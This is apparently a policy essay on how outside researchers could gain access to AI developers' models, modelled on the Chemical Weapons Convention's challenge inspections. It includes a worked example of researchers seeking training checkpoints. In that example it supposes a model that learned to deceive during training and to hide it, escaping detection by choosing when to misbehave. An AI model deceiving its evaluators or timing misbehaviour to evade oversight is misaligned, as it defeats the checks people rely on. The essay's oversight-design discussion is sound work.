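Governments faced a similar problem when they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. An inspector looking for nerve gas might also see military secrets or a drug company's recipes. The negotiators agreed on *managed access*, which lets a site hide things as long as it still helps the inspectors answer their question.

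Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member country can demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another. According to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, the inspection must go ahead unless three quarters of the treaty organisation's Executive Council votes to stop it. Those who want to keep inspectors out must therefore make the case for doing so, as AI companies would if outside researchers had access by default.

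Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a challenge inspection may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists ways to protect secrets. Staff can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. They can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

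In return, the country must give "the greatest degree of access" it can, within its constitution's limits on searches and its protection of property. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in another way, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It can't use these protections to hide a violation. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and they can't keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

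Most of this would transfer well to AI. A company could black out the technical settings in a training log, as a chemical plant covers a control panel. An evaluator could choose 20 of 1,000 checkpoints at random, which would make it risky to hide a problem in any of them. The rule about exits could also be adapted. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the inspected country must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, so that it can't use an argument about access to gain time to remove evidence. A company in a dispute over checkpoints should likewise have to keep them.

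The weakness of challenge inspections is that nobody uses them. The OPCW, which enforces the treaty, reports in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no country had requested one since 1997. Countries have instead asked for improvised investigations, for example in Syria. Governments have practised challenge inspections, but no real dispute has tested the rules. Countries may be put off because requesting an inspection means publicly accusing another government of breaking the treaty. AI researchers would use a right of access more readily if they could ask without accusing anyone.

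### Who should judge an objection?

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Days, if it wants to answer | Knows its own systems best | Towards refusal, especially when there is something to find |
| A joint panel, with one member chosen by each side and an agreed chair | Weeks | Good, if the members know AI and security | Towards splitting the difference; members may hope for work from the company |
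| An independent vetting body | Months at first, less with practice | Depends on whom it can hire | Towards caution, because people will blame it for a leak but rarely for a study that never happened |
| A court | Months or years | Strong on law, weak on AI | Few ties to either side, but better-funded parties can afford better lawyers |

At present, the system's owner decides almost everything. The board committee that can hear Transluce's complaints belongs to OpenAI's foundation, so it may well be fair, but it isn't neutral. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's claim that OpenAI narrowed its four-month project. Researchers at Nightingale, a safety group, warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

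An independent body isn't necessarily better. The regulators who vet researchers under the EU's platform law had approved no requests for internal data almost a year after applications opened. Courts are even slower, but they are the only option in the table that can always force a company to comply.

No single body is suited to making every decision, so it makes sense to divide them. A vetting body could certify researchers in advance, so that they don't have to prove who they are with each request. The company would answer each request first, because it knows which details are sensitive. A joint panel would settle disputes over the company's objections, and a court would step in only if someone ignored the panel's ruling.

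### One request, from start to finish

Suppose three certified university researchers suspect that a developer's model learned to deceive midway through training and then learned to hide it. Apollo Research argues that the final version could escape detection if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too hard to read. Earlier checkpoints might reveal the deception. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely enough to justify checking.

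The researchers ask for 40 checkpoints, the model's unedited reasoning and the data used to train it between checkpoints. They promise to share sensitive material with as few people as practical and to exclude anyone with a financial interest in the developer, as Apollo Research does in its own work. The developer must keep all the checkpoints until the matter is settled.

The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence is unclear. The researchers have to show that their question requires checkpoints, which they can do in a page. The developer then has ten working days to show that access would probably cause a specific harm and that no narrower arrangement would prevent it. If it doesn't reply, the request stands in full.

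On the ninth day the developer objects that the transcripts and training data contain trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy the model. It also says the work would take 300 hours of engineers' time just before a release.

The developer must include a narrower offer with its objection, so it proposes to run 500 fixed questions on checkpoints of last year's model and return only the scores. The researchers reply that an old model is useful for practising methods but can't confirm or rule out a suspicion about the new one. They also want to follow up odd answers, because a fixed test may miss an unfamiliar kind of lie, as Goyal's probes often did.

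They suggest using 12 checkpoints of the new model on the developer's machines. Asking 500 questions at each would produce 6,000 transcripts, or 12 million words at 2,000 words per transcript. The researchers would read them on site and take away 120 transcripts, or 2%, which is far too little to train a copy. If deceptive reasoning jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints, they will ask only for the training data used between those two, an idea borrowed from Apollo.

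After five more working days, the developer accepts the plan for the transcripts. It still refuses to share the data, because even a small sample would reveal where its training tasks come from, and it maintains its objection about staff time. It publishes a short statement explaining what it is refusing, why, and what it has offered instead, without revealing the source of the tasks.

The researchers appeal to a joint panel, which has 15 working days to decide and can read the developer's full explanation in confidence. The panel largely accepts the objection about the data. The researchers may write scoring instructions, and the developer will run them and return the scores and the 50 highest-scoring examples, with clues to their source removed. The panel rejects the objection about staff time because the researchers will bring their own tools, start after the release, and need an engineer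 for 40 hours spread evenly over eight weeks. The whole dispute has taken 30 working days.

| Step | What a norm can supply | What needs someone with power to compel |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the researchers | A shared list that companies agree to respect | Little, unless a company ignores the list |
| Keeping the checkpoints | A promise to keep them | A penalty for deleting them |
| Burden of proof | A published rule | A ruling that binds the company when it hasn't met the burden |
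| Deadline | A published number of days | Access when the company lets the deadline pass |
| Narrower offer | A custom of making one | An order for a better offer if the first is useless |
| Published reason | The company's statement, or the researchers' own account | Protection for researchers whose account the company dislikes |
| Appeal | A panel that both sides agree to use | Documents from a company that won't cooperate |
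| Access after the ruling | Embarrassment for a company that refuses | A court order or a fine |

The power to compel access could come from a statute or from a contract that the developer signed earlier. Without either, a developer that loses the appeal can still refuse it. The researchers could publish the panel's ruling, and other evaluators could count the refusal against the company, but neither step would let anyone outside the company run the checkpoints.
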